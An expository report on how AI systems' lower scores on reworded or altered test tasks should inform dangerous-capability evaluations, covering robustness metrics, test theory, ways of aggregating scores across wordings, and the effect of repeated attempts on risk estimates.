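# Perturbation robustness as evidence in dangerous-capability assessments

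## Capability tests, altered tasks and risk judgements

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests, often before a system's release, and use the results to judge how much risk the system adds. Many AI systems score lower when researchers change a test task by rewording the question, swapping the names in it, or altering the task's rules. Researchers usually call such a deliberate change a perturbation, and a system is robust to a perturbation if it performs as well after the change as before. Poor robustness might mean that the system is less dangerous than its original score suggests, or it might only make that score harder to interpret.

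### From a test score to a decision

Evaluators cannot test for the harm itself, for example by giving an amateur an AI system and waiting to see whether they produce a bioweapon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this example to explain why evaluators use proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Another proxy is the human uplift trial, in which researchers measure how far people get with a difficult task when an AI system helps them. A system's capability score is the share of test tasks it completes. The score is evidence about what the system can do, but Jo and Wilson (2025) stress in *Position* that reading it that way is an inference and not a direct measurement.

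Inferring risk from capability requires a threat model, a stated account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and with which resources. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington research institute, explains that a novice, a trained expert and a state programme start at different distances from a harmful outcome. A skill becomes dangerous when it weakens an obstacle that an actor still faces, so the same AI system can pose very different risks depending on who uses it.

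*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an invented example that covers most of the steps from threat model to conclusion. The threat is a small group that has at most an undergraduate science degree and about 15,000 dollars, and wants to make a dangerous pathogen but mainly lacks the laboratory skill. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Before running it, the evaluators set a threshold of 60%, which is what human novices score. If the AI system scores below 60%, they take this as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the system has the skill, so they need further tests.

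The virology test is suited only to ruling out (concluding that a system lacks a dangerous capability), not to ruling in (concluding that it has one). A system that fails an easy test is probably weak, but one that passes may still be no use in laboratory work.

Several developers have made if-then commitments to add stated safeguards, such as tighter security, limits on access or live monitoring, if a system reaches a stated level of capability. Some also leave a safety buffer so that they can respond before the system reaches the level that worries them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, write that companies and governments partly rely on these evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. They also report that several companies released systems with additional safeguards in 2025 because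 testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Those companies acted without first establishing that the systems could provide such help. In practice, much therefore depends on whether a system scores low enough for the developer to rule the capability out.

### Ways of altering a task

In a simple school problem, Maria buys three notebooks at five dollars each, and the student works out how much she pays. A tester can alter this problem in at least five ways.

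| Alteration | Altered problem | Right response | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | One notebook costs five dollars. What is Maria's bill for three? | 15 dollars | Yes |
| Renaming | Tomás buys three rulers at five dollars each. | 15 dollars | Yes |
| Added irrelevant material | Maria, whose brother owns a red bicycle, buys three notebooks at five dollars each. | 15 dollars | Yes |
| Changed rules | Maria's country writes all numbers in base eight. | "17", meaning one eight and seven ones | No |
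| Removed or false information | The price is missing, or Maria takes three notebooks from a box that holds two. | Ask for the price, or point out the contradiction | No |

Only the first three are meaning-preserving perturbations, because they leave the task and its solution unchanged. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the method with a test set of 677 pairs of school mathematics problems. In 341 pairs, the problems differ only in the characters' names, and in the other 336 they differ only in how a number is written, such as "60%" and "60 percent". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, treats a drop in performance after such changes as a failure of robustness, an interpretation that depends on the task having stayed the same.

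A counterfactual variant changes a problem's usual rules so that a remembered answer no longer works. A system that answers "15" to the base-eight problem has solved it in base ten instead. But base eight is also harder for most people, and a lower score on such a variant can reflect the extra difficulty as well as the loss of help from memory.

Tests that remove information or supply false information also measure whether a system catches and repairs errors, which matters for real work but goes beyond the original task. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a job over many steps. One of its tasks, about a company acquisition, left out a figure needed for the calculation. The correct final answer stayed the same, but the agent had to notice the gap and ask for the figure first. Other versions gave the agent a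 wrong description of a tool. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) went further and included questions with no answer, where the right response is to refuse or flag the problem, so a system that refused everything would do very well on those questions.

Types of alteration are not always clearly distinct. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes variants of school math problems that often change the underlying facts but keep the original calculation and final number, so a problem can change even when its answer does not. Golsefid also counts contradictory instructions, such as one to ignore the question, among the changes that preserve the answer. That is formally correct, but a system that fails on such a task may have followed the added instruction even though it could do the calculation.

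Even simple rewording can produce a faulty problem. Golsefid used a language model to generate 5,673 altered problems and discarded 1,200 of them, about a fifth, after automatic checks, such as whether the meaning was preserved. Other language models did part of the checking, and Golsefid lists human validation as future work. Any faulty variant that the checks miss lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the system under test.

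### Measuring the drop

Let C be the clean score, the score on the original tasks, and P the perturbed score, the score on their altered versions. Three measures of the change are in use:

- drop in percentage points = C − P
- relative loss = (C − P) / C
- ratio of perturbed to clean score = P / C, which equals 1 minus the relative loss

If a system's score falls from 80% to 60%, the change can be reported as a drop of 20 percentage points, a relative loss of 25% or a ratio of 0.75. A reader who takes "a 25% loss" to mean 25 points will wrongly conclude that the system now scores 55%, and one who takes "a 20% drop" to be a relative loss will wrongly conclude that it scores 64%.

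Absolute and relative losses are easy to confuse because papers describe them in similar ways. Xu and colleagues report relative loss as "relative degradation", while *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) uses "degradation" for the difference between clean and perturbed scores. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition on mathematical reasoning, lists a fall from 70% to 20% with "(50%)" beside it. This is the drop in percentage points; the relative loss is about 71%.

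Which of two drops in performance looks larger can depend on whether they are measured in points or as a share of the score on the unaltered tasks. Xu and colleagues found that perturbation lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 85.5 to 80.6 on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and from 34.0 to 29.7 on Toolathlon, a set of long jobs across several software applications. The APEX-Agents drop is slightly larger in points (4.9 against 4.3), but the Toolathlon drop is more than twice as large in relative terms (12.6% against 5.7%). Xu and colleagues divide by the unaltered score because a system that starts low can drop by only a few points and would otherwise look robust.

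Relative loss, the drop in score divided by the clean score, is unstable when the clean score is very low. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High scored 16.0 on the clean Toolathlon tasks and 8.3 on the altered ones, a relative loss of 48%. With 25 clean tasks, a score of 16 means four solved tasks. Solving one fewer would have lowered the relative loss to about 31%, and solving one more would have raised it to about 58%. A relative loss should therefore be reported with both scores and the number of tasks.

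Altering a task can also raise a score. In *PROOF* (2026), which tests factual knowledge under different wordings, the same concise instruction lowered one system's score by 26.53 points and raised another's by 14.77, although the facts, the answer options and the correct answers had not changed. These are the extremes among 18 systems, and nobody tested them individually for statistical significance. They still show that a clean score is not an upper limit, because another wording may suit the system better than the original. This matters particularly to evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who usually want to know the best a system can do. Trying to bring out that performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training is called elicitation.

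An average score can stay the same while results on individual problems change. *Fragile Reasoning* counts "flips", problems that a system solves in the original version and fails in the altered one. If, out of a hundred problems, a system fails ten it had solved and solves ten it had failed, it has ten flips and a relative loss of zero. Anyone relying on it for one particular problem still has reason to worry.

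### Two separate questions

It is tempting to treat "does robustness matter for risk?" as one question. It contains two, which need different evidence.

**Should evaluators adjust the capability score?** Suppose that, on the virology test described by McCaslin and colleagues, an AI system scores 72% on the original questions and 54% on reworded ones, a ratio of 0.75. The original score is above the 60% threshold and leads to further testing. If evaluators applied the same threshold to the reworded score, they would rule the capability out. Their decision about the same system therefore depends on which score they use.

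The perturbed score is not automatically the better one to use, for two reasons. First, the threshold came from novices who answered the original questions. They might also have done worse on the reworded ones, so a fair comparison would need their score on those. Second, the right adjustment depends on why the system's score fell. The clean score may be too high because of contamination (the presence of test tasks or their solutions in the system's training data) or a shortcut (a cue that yields the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure). Or the new wording may have caused errors in a system that does have the skill, in which case 72% is the more accurate score.

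If a system solves a well-known planning puzzle but fails once the rules change, it is reasonable to expect it to fail when an attack has to fit an unfamiliar computer network, or when a laboratory procedure goes wrong in a way that no manual describes. But this is still a hypothesis, and testing it requires results from the same systems on both the puzzles and the new tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that ordinary benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and any claim that scores on altered puzzles do so needs evidence too.

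Whether a test score is trustworthy and whether puzzle results predict performance on other tests are separate questions that can have different answers. If the solutions to a cybersecurity test have leaked into a system's training data, evaluators should distrust its score on the unaltered version of that test, whether or not puzzle results predict anything. Puzzle results might turn out to be a rough guide to which systems cope better with novelty. That would still not justify taking 25% off a system's biology score because it lost 25% on a puzzle, since a correlation across systems does not show how large a drop on one test to expect from a drop on another.

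### What mistakes cost

An evaluator who discounts a score too readily risks missing a danger. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) notes that evaluation results inform decisions that require clear-cut choices, so a test that fails to identify a critical capability can have serious consequences. The risk is greatest when the lower score is used to rule out a harmful capability. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not yet sufficient for that purpose. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that evaluators treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins, since better prompts or tools might reveal more capability than the test did.

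Caution also has drawbacks. If a high score reflects leaked answers and the system cannot do the harmful task, extra safeguards add no protection and keep a useful product from people who need it. In cybersecurity, those people include defenders. CSIS points out that the skills that make AI systems good at penetrating software can also help protect it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Repeated false alarms could also make people more likely to ignore later warnings.

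Which of the two errors is worse depends on the decision, especially on whether anyone can undo it. A developer that has restricted an online service can lift the restriction if further tests find no dangerous capability, but it has no practical way to recall a system's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy) once it has published them.

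## What a lower score on altered tasks says about capability

Whether a drop in performance on altered tasks should lower a capability score depends on what the evaluator takes the score to measure. The standard is fairly clear for an algorithm that detects a rare disease. A capable one finds the disease in patients who have it and raises few false alarms about others, in the population where doctors will use it. General-purpose AI systems have no such agreed standard, and a single benchmark question may call for factual recall, language skill and several kinds of reasoning. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. Evaluators with different theories can draw different conclusions from the same answers.

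### Ability, wording and luck

Most AI benchmarks implicitly rely on classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and treats a person's test score as a true score plus random error. The error averages zero and does not depend on ability, so over enough questions the average score should approach the true one. Jo and Wilson doubt that this suits AI systems, because wording can push their results consistently in one direction. They add a term for it:

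observed score = ability on the item + systematic effect of the wording + random error

An item is one test question or task. Ability on an item is the system's success rate across all the ways people would naturally phrase it. The wording effect is how much a particular phrasing raises or lowers that rate. Random error covers chance variation in a single run, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. A fuller version adds terms for the system's settings and for the surrounding context, such as standing instructions from the developer.

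Suppose a system's ability on an item is 70%, the original wording adds 10 points, and a new wording subtracts 5. Over many runs, the system succeeds 80% of the time on the original item and 65% of the time on the reworded one. The score drops by 15 points although the system's ability has not changed, and neither score equals that ability.

To recover the ability from such scores, Jo and Wilson assume that the wording effects average zero over an item's natural phrasings. Without this assumption, one could subtract 10 points from every ability, add 10 to every wording effect and predict the same scores. The assumption cannot be checked on a benchmark with one phrasing per item, because each item gives one observed number for two unknowns. Adding more items does not solve the problem, because the questions usually come from the same people or procedure and have a similar style, so their wording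 effects may all shift scores in the same direction instead of canceling out.

Testing several phrasings of each item helps, but the average score may still differ from the true ability. As the number of rewordings grows, the average approaches the ability plus the average effect of those rewordings. The estimate gets closer to the truth only if the rewordings resemble natural phrasings better than the original did. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that paraphrases written by a language model lowered scores little for most of the systems they tested and sometimes raised them. They suggest that such a paraphraser may standardise the language and so make the questions easier.

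Jo and Wilson tested seven small language models on eight short tasks, comparing scores on each question's original wording with scores on 20 rewordings. The two scores differed by up to 15 points, and either could be higher. On a rhyming task, the original wording understated one model's performance and overstated that of two others. On a task about causes, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording but lower on the rewordings.

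Rewordings also create a statistical trap. If evaluators put 100 tasks in 10 phrasings each, they get 1,000 results, but a system that finds a task hard will tend to fail it in most phrasings. The results form 100 clusters, and treating them as 1,000 independent results makes the score look too precise. Jo and Wilson instead use a clustered bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the phrasings of each task together.
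2. Average the results within each task, then average over the tasks.
3. Repeat this many times and use the spread of the averages as the margin of error.

A score of 80% from 1,000 independent results has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. If the results instead came from 100 tasks with ten phrasings each, and all phrasings of a task always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent results and the margin would be about 8 points. Real systems fall in between. Romanou and colleagues divided the variation in right and wrong answers into a part due to the item and a part due to the wording, and found that wording accounted for up to half. They ran each prompt only once, so the wording part also includes random variation between runs and is an upper bound. If exactly half of the variation comes from the item, the 1,000 results carry about as much information as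 182 independent ones, and the margin is about 6 points. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators with a fixed budget use at least three phrasings per task and as many tasks as they can then afford.

### Harder tasks and weaker systems

A meaning-preserving perturbation changes the wording effect, whereas a counterfactual variant is really a new item and may be harder than the old one. Item response theory, which underlies many modern school and admissions tests, separates a test-taker's ability from an item's difficulty. In its simplest form:

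chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a system has a 50% chance of success when the two are equal. If an alteration raises a task's difficulty from 0 to 2, the chance of success for a system with an ability of 2 falls from 88% to 50%, although its ability has not changed.

| Ability | Success at difficulty 0 | Success at difficulty 2 | Relative loss |
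|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 43% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 10% |

The alteration adds the same difficulty for all three systems, yet the relative loss ranges from 10% to 76%. A stronger system can therefore look much more robust simply because its ability exceeds what the tasks require. Reducing the middle system's score by 43% and the strongest system's by 10% partly penalises the middle system for being weaker, which its clean score already reflects.

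One system's results cannot show whether the change made the task harder or the original score overstated the system's ability, because the formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty. A fall from 88% to 50% also fits a system with a true ability of 0 that had help from memory on the original. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators need results from other test-takers, such as people who have seen neither version. If their success rate falls too, the variant is probably harder. This comparison is imperfect, since people and AI systems may find different things difficult, and Jo and Wilson leave open what it means for a problem to be intrinsically hard for an AI system.

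Another family of theories, cognitive diagnostic models, describes capability as a set of separate skills. A system with all the skills that a question needs still gets it wrong with some probability, called a slip. A system that lacks a skill may still be right by chance or through a shortcut, which counts as a guess. An invented example shows how little two scores can reveal:

| | Questions for which it has the skills | Guess rate, original → altered | Slip rate, original → altered | Clean score | Perturbed score |
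|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: the alteration removes a shortcut | 60% | 45% → 25% | 5% → 5% | 75% | 67% |
| System B: the alteration causes slips | 71% | 25% → 25% | 5% → 16% | 75% | 67% |

Systems A and B both score 75% on the original tasks and 67% on the altered ones. But A has the skills needed for 60% of the questions and B for 71%, and a shortcut raised only A's score on the original tasks.

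The choice of theory can determine which skill looks weak. When Jo and Wilson used a cognitive diagnostic model, poor results on a film-recommendation task lowered the estimate of a system's social reasoning. A different model, which allowed for errors caused by missing world knowledge, gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. Similarly, evaluators could interpret a failure on a reworded virology question as a sign of weak biology knowledge or poor reading comprehension.

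Some researchers would skip such theories and ask only whether a score predicts real-world outcomes. Jo and Wilson agree that those outcomes are the final test, but reply that a theory shows exactly what a score predicts. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have another reason to want a theory, because the severe harms they worry about have rarely or never happened, which leaves few outcomes to test a score against.

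### Five causes of a drop

A single failed item is weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that unstable output, ambiguous wording or scoring software that misreads the answer can each cause a failure, and recommends looking for a consistent pattern across similar items. When scores drop consistently, evaluators can test at least five explanations.

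| Cause | Check | Result that supports it | Lower the ability estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Write fresh tasks that match the originals in skill and difficulty | The fresh score is well below the clean score | Yes, towards the fresh score |
| Shortcuts | Remove the question and leave only the answer options | The system still beats chance | Yes |
| Extra work | Raise the limit on time or computation | The perturbed score recovers | No, if the actor in the threat model can afford it |
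| Unfamiliar vocabulary | Supply a glossary | The perturbed score recovers | No, if the actor can explain the terms too |
| Broken variants | Verify that each variant has a solution | Some variants have none | No; remove them and score again |

Memorisation is a real concern. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in their philosophical analysis *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs. Evaluators should still correct for it with fresh tasks rather than altered ones, which may have become harder in other ways. They also have to show that the fresh tasks match the originals, for instance by giving both sets to people who have seen neither.

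Lowering a capability estimate to account for memorisation makes sense when the threat model requires the system to solve new problems. If the threat model only requires the system to supply a known hazardous procedure, a correctly memorised answer may be all the user needs.

Removing the question exposes cues in the answer options, such as a correct option that is always the longest, but misses cues inside the question. Harding and Sharadin describe how BERT, an older language model, appeared to judge whether one sentence follows from another but largely relied on rules of thumb, such as how many words the sentences shared. Researchers discovered this by writing examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer. Evaluators therefore need to test a model both without the questions and on examples where shortcuts fail before they can rule out shortcuts on a multiple-choice test.

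A model may score lower on an altered task because the task takes more steps or more computation than the original. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning on six benchmarks. The typing or spacing change that hurt it most on each benchmark lowered its score by 9.3 points on average, which overstates the typical loss from such changes. They treat their results as a lower bound on how well GPT-5 can perform on altered questions, and only a run with more reasoning could show how much of the loss remains.

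Suppose a puzzle replaces "pick up" and "put down" with invented words, and a glossary translates them back. If the glossary restores a system's score, the system may have reasoned through the puzzle, or it may have reused a memorised solution to the original. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by running the same comparison, with and without the glossary, on new puzzles whose solutions the system cannot have memorised.

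It is best to deal with broken variants before doing the other checks, because those checks can't make an unsolvable task solvable. For a computer task, an evaluator can run a known solution from start to finish to confirm that the altered version is still solvable. For wording changes, Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 examples of every combination of benchmark and alteration, and asked three experts to label smaller samples of the riskiest kinds of alteration. The altered question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

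A score can drop for several reasons at once. In a hypothetical case, a system solves 80 of 100 original tasks but only 50 of the altered versions. Ten of the altered tasks turn out to be unsolvable, so the system solved 50 of the 90 valid ones, or 56%. With a larger computing budget, it solves 63 of the 90, or 70%, while its score on the original tasks stays at 80%. It also scores 70% on new matched tasks with that larger budget. This evidence supports lowering the estimate of the system's ability by about 10 points, a third of the original drop.

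### Competence and performance

A system may have a skill but fail to show it when a task involves extra work or unfamiliar vocabulary. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a creature or system knows, from performance, what it does with that knowledge in a given situation. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies' poor control of their hands, for example, hides their knowledge that objects fall. They drop their toys as if they didn't know this, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float without support, which suggests that the floating surprises them.

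Removing an obstacle does not always reveal a hidden skill. Chimpanzees cannot produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing does not require speech, his failure was stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their inability to speak was.

Firestone describes a similar case in machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them did little or no better than chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers several obstacles that might have hidden the skill, including differences in eyesight, a restricted choice of answers and a task tailored to humans, but finds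 that none explains the result. He concludes that these networks really lacked the ability, but allows that a fairer test might still reveal it.

Evaluators can therefore sensibly count a drop in score against competence to the extent that it persists after they remove plausible obstacles. The weakness of this rule is that a determined defender of a system can always propose another obstacle. Firestone's method limits this by requiring a specific obstacle and an experiment that removes it or accounts for it. Evaluators still have to ask whether the actor in the threat model could remove the obstacle as they did, because a competence that nobody can bring out does no harm.

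### Success when the system tries

Harding and Sharadin propose a more exact definition. On their account, a system can do something if, under some set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt and settings, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A system tries, even if it has no intention or will, when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task and not at something else, such as repeating a stored answer.

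They suggest testing this with perturbations. If a system answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", the evaluator creates a counterfactual variant by changing something that matters, such as replacing 23 with 24, and the answer should change. The evaluator also tries a meaning-preserving perturbation, such as writing "plus" for "+", and the answer should stay the same. A system instructed to answer "57" to everything fails when the numbers change.

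Harding and Sharadin's procedure can give a brittle system a perfect record, because the evaluator discards outputs that fail their test for trying instead of counting them as errors. Suppose a system answers 100 questions correctly but gives a different answer to 60 of them after a harmless rewording. The evaluator keeps only the other 40, all of which the system answered correctly. Harding and Sharadin recognise this danger and advise caution when a system tries on only a narrow range of questions. But some of the 60 changed answers may be ordinary mistakes by a system that was attempting the task, much as a person who mishears a sum is still trying to add. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test is only one way to detect trying, and that for some skills, such as translation, any change to the input may matter.

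Harding and Sharadin's account also conflicts with Jo and Wilson's over which success rate matters, a question central to risk. Jo and Wilson define ability as an average over natural phrasings, so a system that succeeds 80% of the time with one wording may have an ability of only 70%. Harding and Sharadin ask how the system performs under the best available conditions, so the relevant figure is 80%, unless memorization or a shortcut explains it. The average better predicts how well a system will serve ordinary users, who phrase things in many ways. But performance under the best conditions matters more when someone searches for the wording that works, and a drop under other wordings is then a weak reason to lower the score.

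The best conditions must be ones the user can create. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. Users of a company's website can change their prompts but not the filters that screen the system's output. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the underlying model would keep its general ability, but the deployed product would lack that ability. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the filter. Conversely, a model that has only memorised answers lacks the general ability but can succeed when it is asked only questions it has seen before.

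The definition has trouble with a system whose training prevents it from ever trying. If no prompt could make a system write hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried. A possible fix, which Harding and Sharadin borrow from the philosophy of action, is to require that some action available to the system would lead to success. They also treat success after a little further training as indirect evidence that the original system had the ability. A refusal on an altered task is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks the ability until evaluators have tried to overcome the refusal.

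### How much reliability a capability requires

Firestone sets no minimum success rate. Competent speakers make grammatical slips, and competence is compatible with frequent failure if something else explains the failures. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, to exclude lucky guesses, but they give no number either. They say that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones, such as producing hate speech, success in a single situation may be a concern.

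*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, defines capability by thresholds on the chance of success. A task is within a system's reliable capability if that chance is at or above a chosen level, and practically impossible for the system if it is close to zero. Many tasks fall in between. If the chosen level is 80%, the system from the earlier example, with an ability of 2, is reliably capable of the original task (88%) but not of the harder variant (50%). If the level is 40%, it is reliably capable of both.

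A drop from 88% to 50% therefore changes the verdict under one threshold but not the other, and both rates are far from zero. For a dangerous capability, even a 5% success rate might be enough if the user can try repeatedly and recognise a success, while a user with one chance would need a much higher rate.

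## When robustness should change a risk estimate

A lower score on altered tasks matters for a decision only if it could change what the developer does. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a harm that costs 20. They are worth adding if the AI system raises the chance of that harm by more than 5 percentage points. If evaluators first estimate the increase at 30 points, then lower their estimate to 10 because the system did badly on reworded tasks, they should still recommend the safeguards. If the safeguards cost 4 units, the threshold is 20 points and the same revision reverses the recommendation.

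That increase depends on the test score, but also on how often the actor in the threat model can try, whether they can recognise a good result, and how many steps have to succeed.

### Four ways to combine the scores

In the earlier example, a system scored 72% on a virology test in its original wording and 54% on reworded versions, and evaluators rule the capability out if a system scores below 60%. The 54% could be the average of four rewordings, on which the system scored 78%, 58%, 50% and 30%, with novices scoring 60% on every version.

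| Rule | Question it answers | Result | Against the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all five versions | How often does the system succeed for people who phrase the task in ordinary ways? | 58% | Below |
| Take the best version | How well does it work for someone who can find the most favourable wording? | 78% | Above |
| Take the worst version | What success rate can a user count on under every wording tested? | 30% | Below |
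| Report clean and perturbed scores separately | How much does the result depend on the wording? | 72% and 54% | One on each side |

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the purpose of a test should determine how evaluators combine results. They ran language models on 39 tasks, with many paraphrases of each instruction. They recommend the average score for developers who want to describe a new model's general performance, and the maximum for someone building a single application around one fixed instruction, who can choose the instruction that works best. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average. An attacker who can try many wordings and keep the best one is in the same position as the application builder, so the relevant figure for that attacker is 74%.

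Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, the best result multiplied by one minus the gap between the best and the average. For Falcon-Instruct-7b on the rhyming task, this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. They intend it for choosing a model for a platform with many uses, where both peak performance and consistency matter. In a danger assessment, the formula would lower a system's score for poor results on wordings that a determined actor would abandon.

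When evaluators take the best version of a prompt, the result depends on how many versions they try. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one model's score on the best paraphrase of each query rose from 29 with a single paraphrase to 49 with six and 55 with eleven. Its score on the worst paraphrase fell from 29 to 9. If two laboratories use the same rule but try different numbers of versions, their results will therefore not be comparable.

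Luck also inflates the best score. If ten wordings all have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on 100 tasks with independent outcomes, the highest of the ten scores will be about 58% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to choose the wording on one set of examples and measure its performance on another, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities can do the same.

The worst score suits users who rely on the system but cannot control how others phrase inputs, such as a company that uses it to detect intrusions. A related measure for repeated runs is the chance that every attempt succeeds, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes as a pessimistic bound on capability. When the capability is dangerous, a pessimistic estimate of it can make the system look safer than it is.

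Reporting the scores separately loses the least information, but someone still has to decide which score to act on. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed. Their experiment averaged over wordings and held the model's settings constant. It did not let a model produce several answers and keep the best, so its scores do not measure what a user could get by retrying.

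### When the actor can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. This is the actor's real chance of success only if they can tell which attempt worked. Someone who asks for a computer program can often check by running it.

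An average success rate of 20% across wordings can mean either that the system succeeds one time in five on every wording, or that it always succeeds on one wording in five and never on the others.

| Meaning of the 20% | Ten attempts with one randomly chosen wording | Ten attempts, each with a new random wording |
|---|---|---|
| Every wording works one time in five | 89% | 89% |
| One wording in five always works, the rest never | 20% | 89% |

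In the second situation, repeating the same wording achieves nothing, because every attempt has the same result as the first. Varying the wording brings the chance of success back to 89%, provided that each new wording is drawn independently from a large pool. If there are exactly five wordings and the actor tries each once, success is certain by the fifth attempt. A system that is very sensitive to wording can be almost as useful to a persistent person as one that fails at random, and this would not be apparent from its low average score.

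A capability score of 20% may also mean that the system always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others. An actor who needs one of the unsolved tasks then gains nothing from repeating or rewording the request. Evaluators can tell whether this is the case only by running each task several times in several wordings. They should then calculate the chance of success for each task and average the results, instead of putting the overall 20% into the formula.

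Most real cases lie between complete independence and complete repetition. *UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough correction: k attempts whose outcomes have a correlation of r count as about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts count as about 1.8 independent ones, so a 20% chance of success per attempt gives only about a 33% chance of at least one success. Attempts become correlated when the system's settings make it give nearly the same answer each time, or when one missing fact or broken tool makes them all fail. The chance of success can also change between attempts, because an actor may learn from a failure or a defender may notice it and fix the weakness.

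*Bank-World*, a test of AI agents on 25 banking tasks, shows how much the choice between "at least once" and "every time" can matter. *Bank-World* (2026) gives results for three models that attempted every task eight times in the same setting:

| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini | 19 | 0 |
| Opus | 17 | 6 |

A bank that needs dependable results would choose Opus, but someone who can retry and check the results would do at least as well with either of the others. The differences in the middle column are small enough that they could be due to chance. But a rule that discounted unreliable systems would rate Gemini as far less dangerous than Opus, even though Gemini solved two more tasks.

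Estimating success over many attempts takes many runs. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that measuring the success rate in a few runs and putting it into the formula gives biased results. If a system's true chance on a task is 20% and the evaluators run it five times, about a third of the time they see no successes and conclude that ten attempts would also fail. Over many repetitions, their estimate of the chance of at least one success in ten attempts averages 63%, while the true chance is 89%. The standard method, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, requires at least as many runs as the number of attempts in question. Evaluators run the task 20 times, for example, and calculate what share of all possible groups of ten runs contains a success. This method also assumes that the runs are independent.

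Retries make a drop in the score matter less. Suppose altered wording halves a system's chance per attempt from 20% to 10%, and attempts are independent:

| Attempts | Chance at 20% per attempt | Chance at 10% per attempt | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | Under 1% |

Evaluators who took 50% off the risk would be right about an actor with one attempt and badly wrong about an actor with fifty.

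### When every step has to work

If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed and nobody can correct an error, its chance of success is the product of the chances for the individual steps. At 90% per step it is 0.9^10, or 35%, and at 80% per step it is 0.8^10, or 11%. An 11% relative drop in the chance of success at each step therefore reduces the whole plan's chance by 69%. In the opening example, the developer should add costly safeguards if the risk rises by more than 20 points. If the actor had no chance without the system, this drop would reverse the decision, because the risk would rise by 11 points instead of 35.

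An unreliable system is therefore much less dangerous in such a plan, as long as the lower figure reflects the conditions the actor would face. A drop caused by odd spelling in the test instructions is irrelevant to an actor who can spell, but one caused by unexpected software error messages is highly relevant to an attack on an unfamiliar network, where such messages are common.

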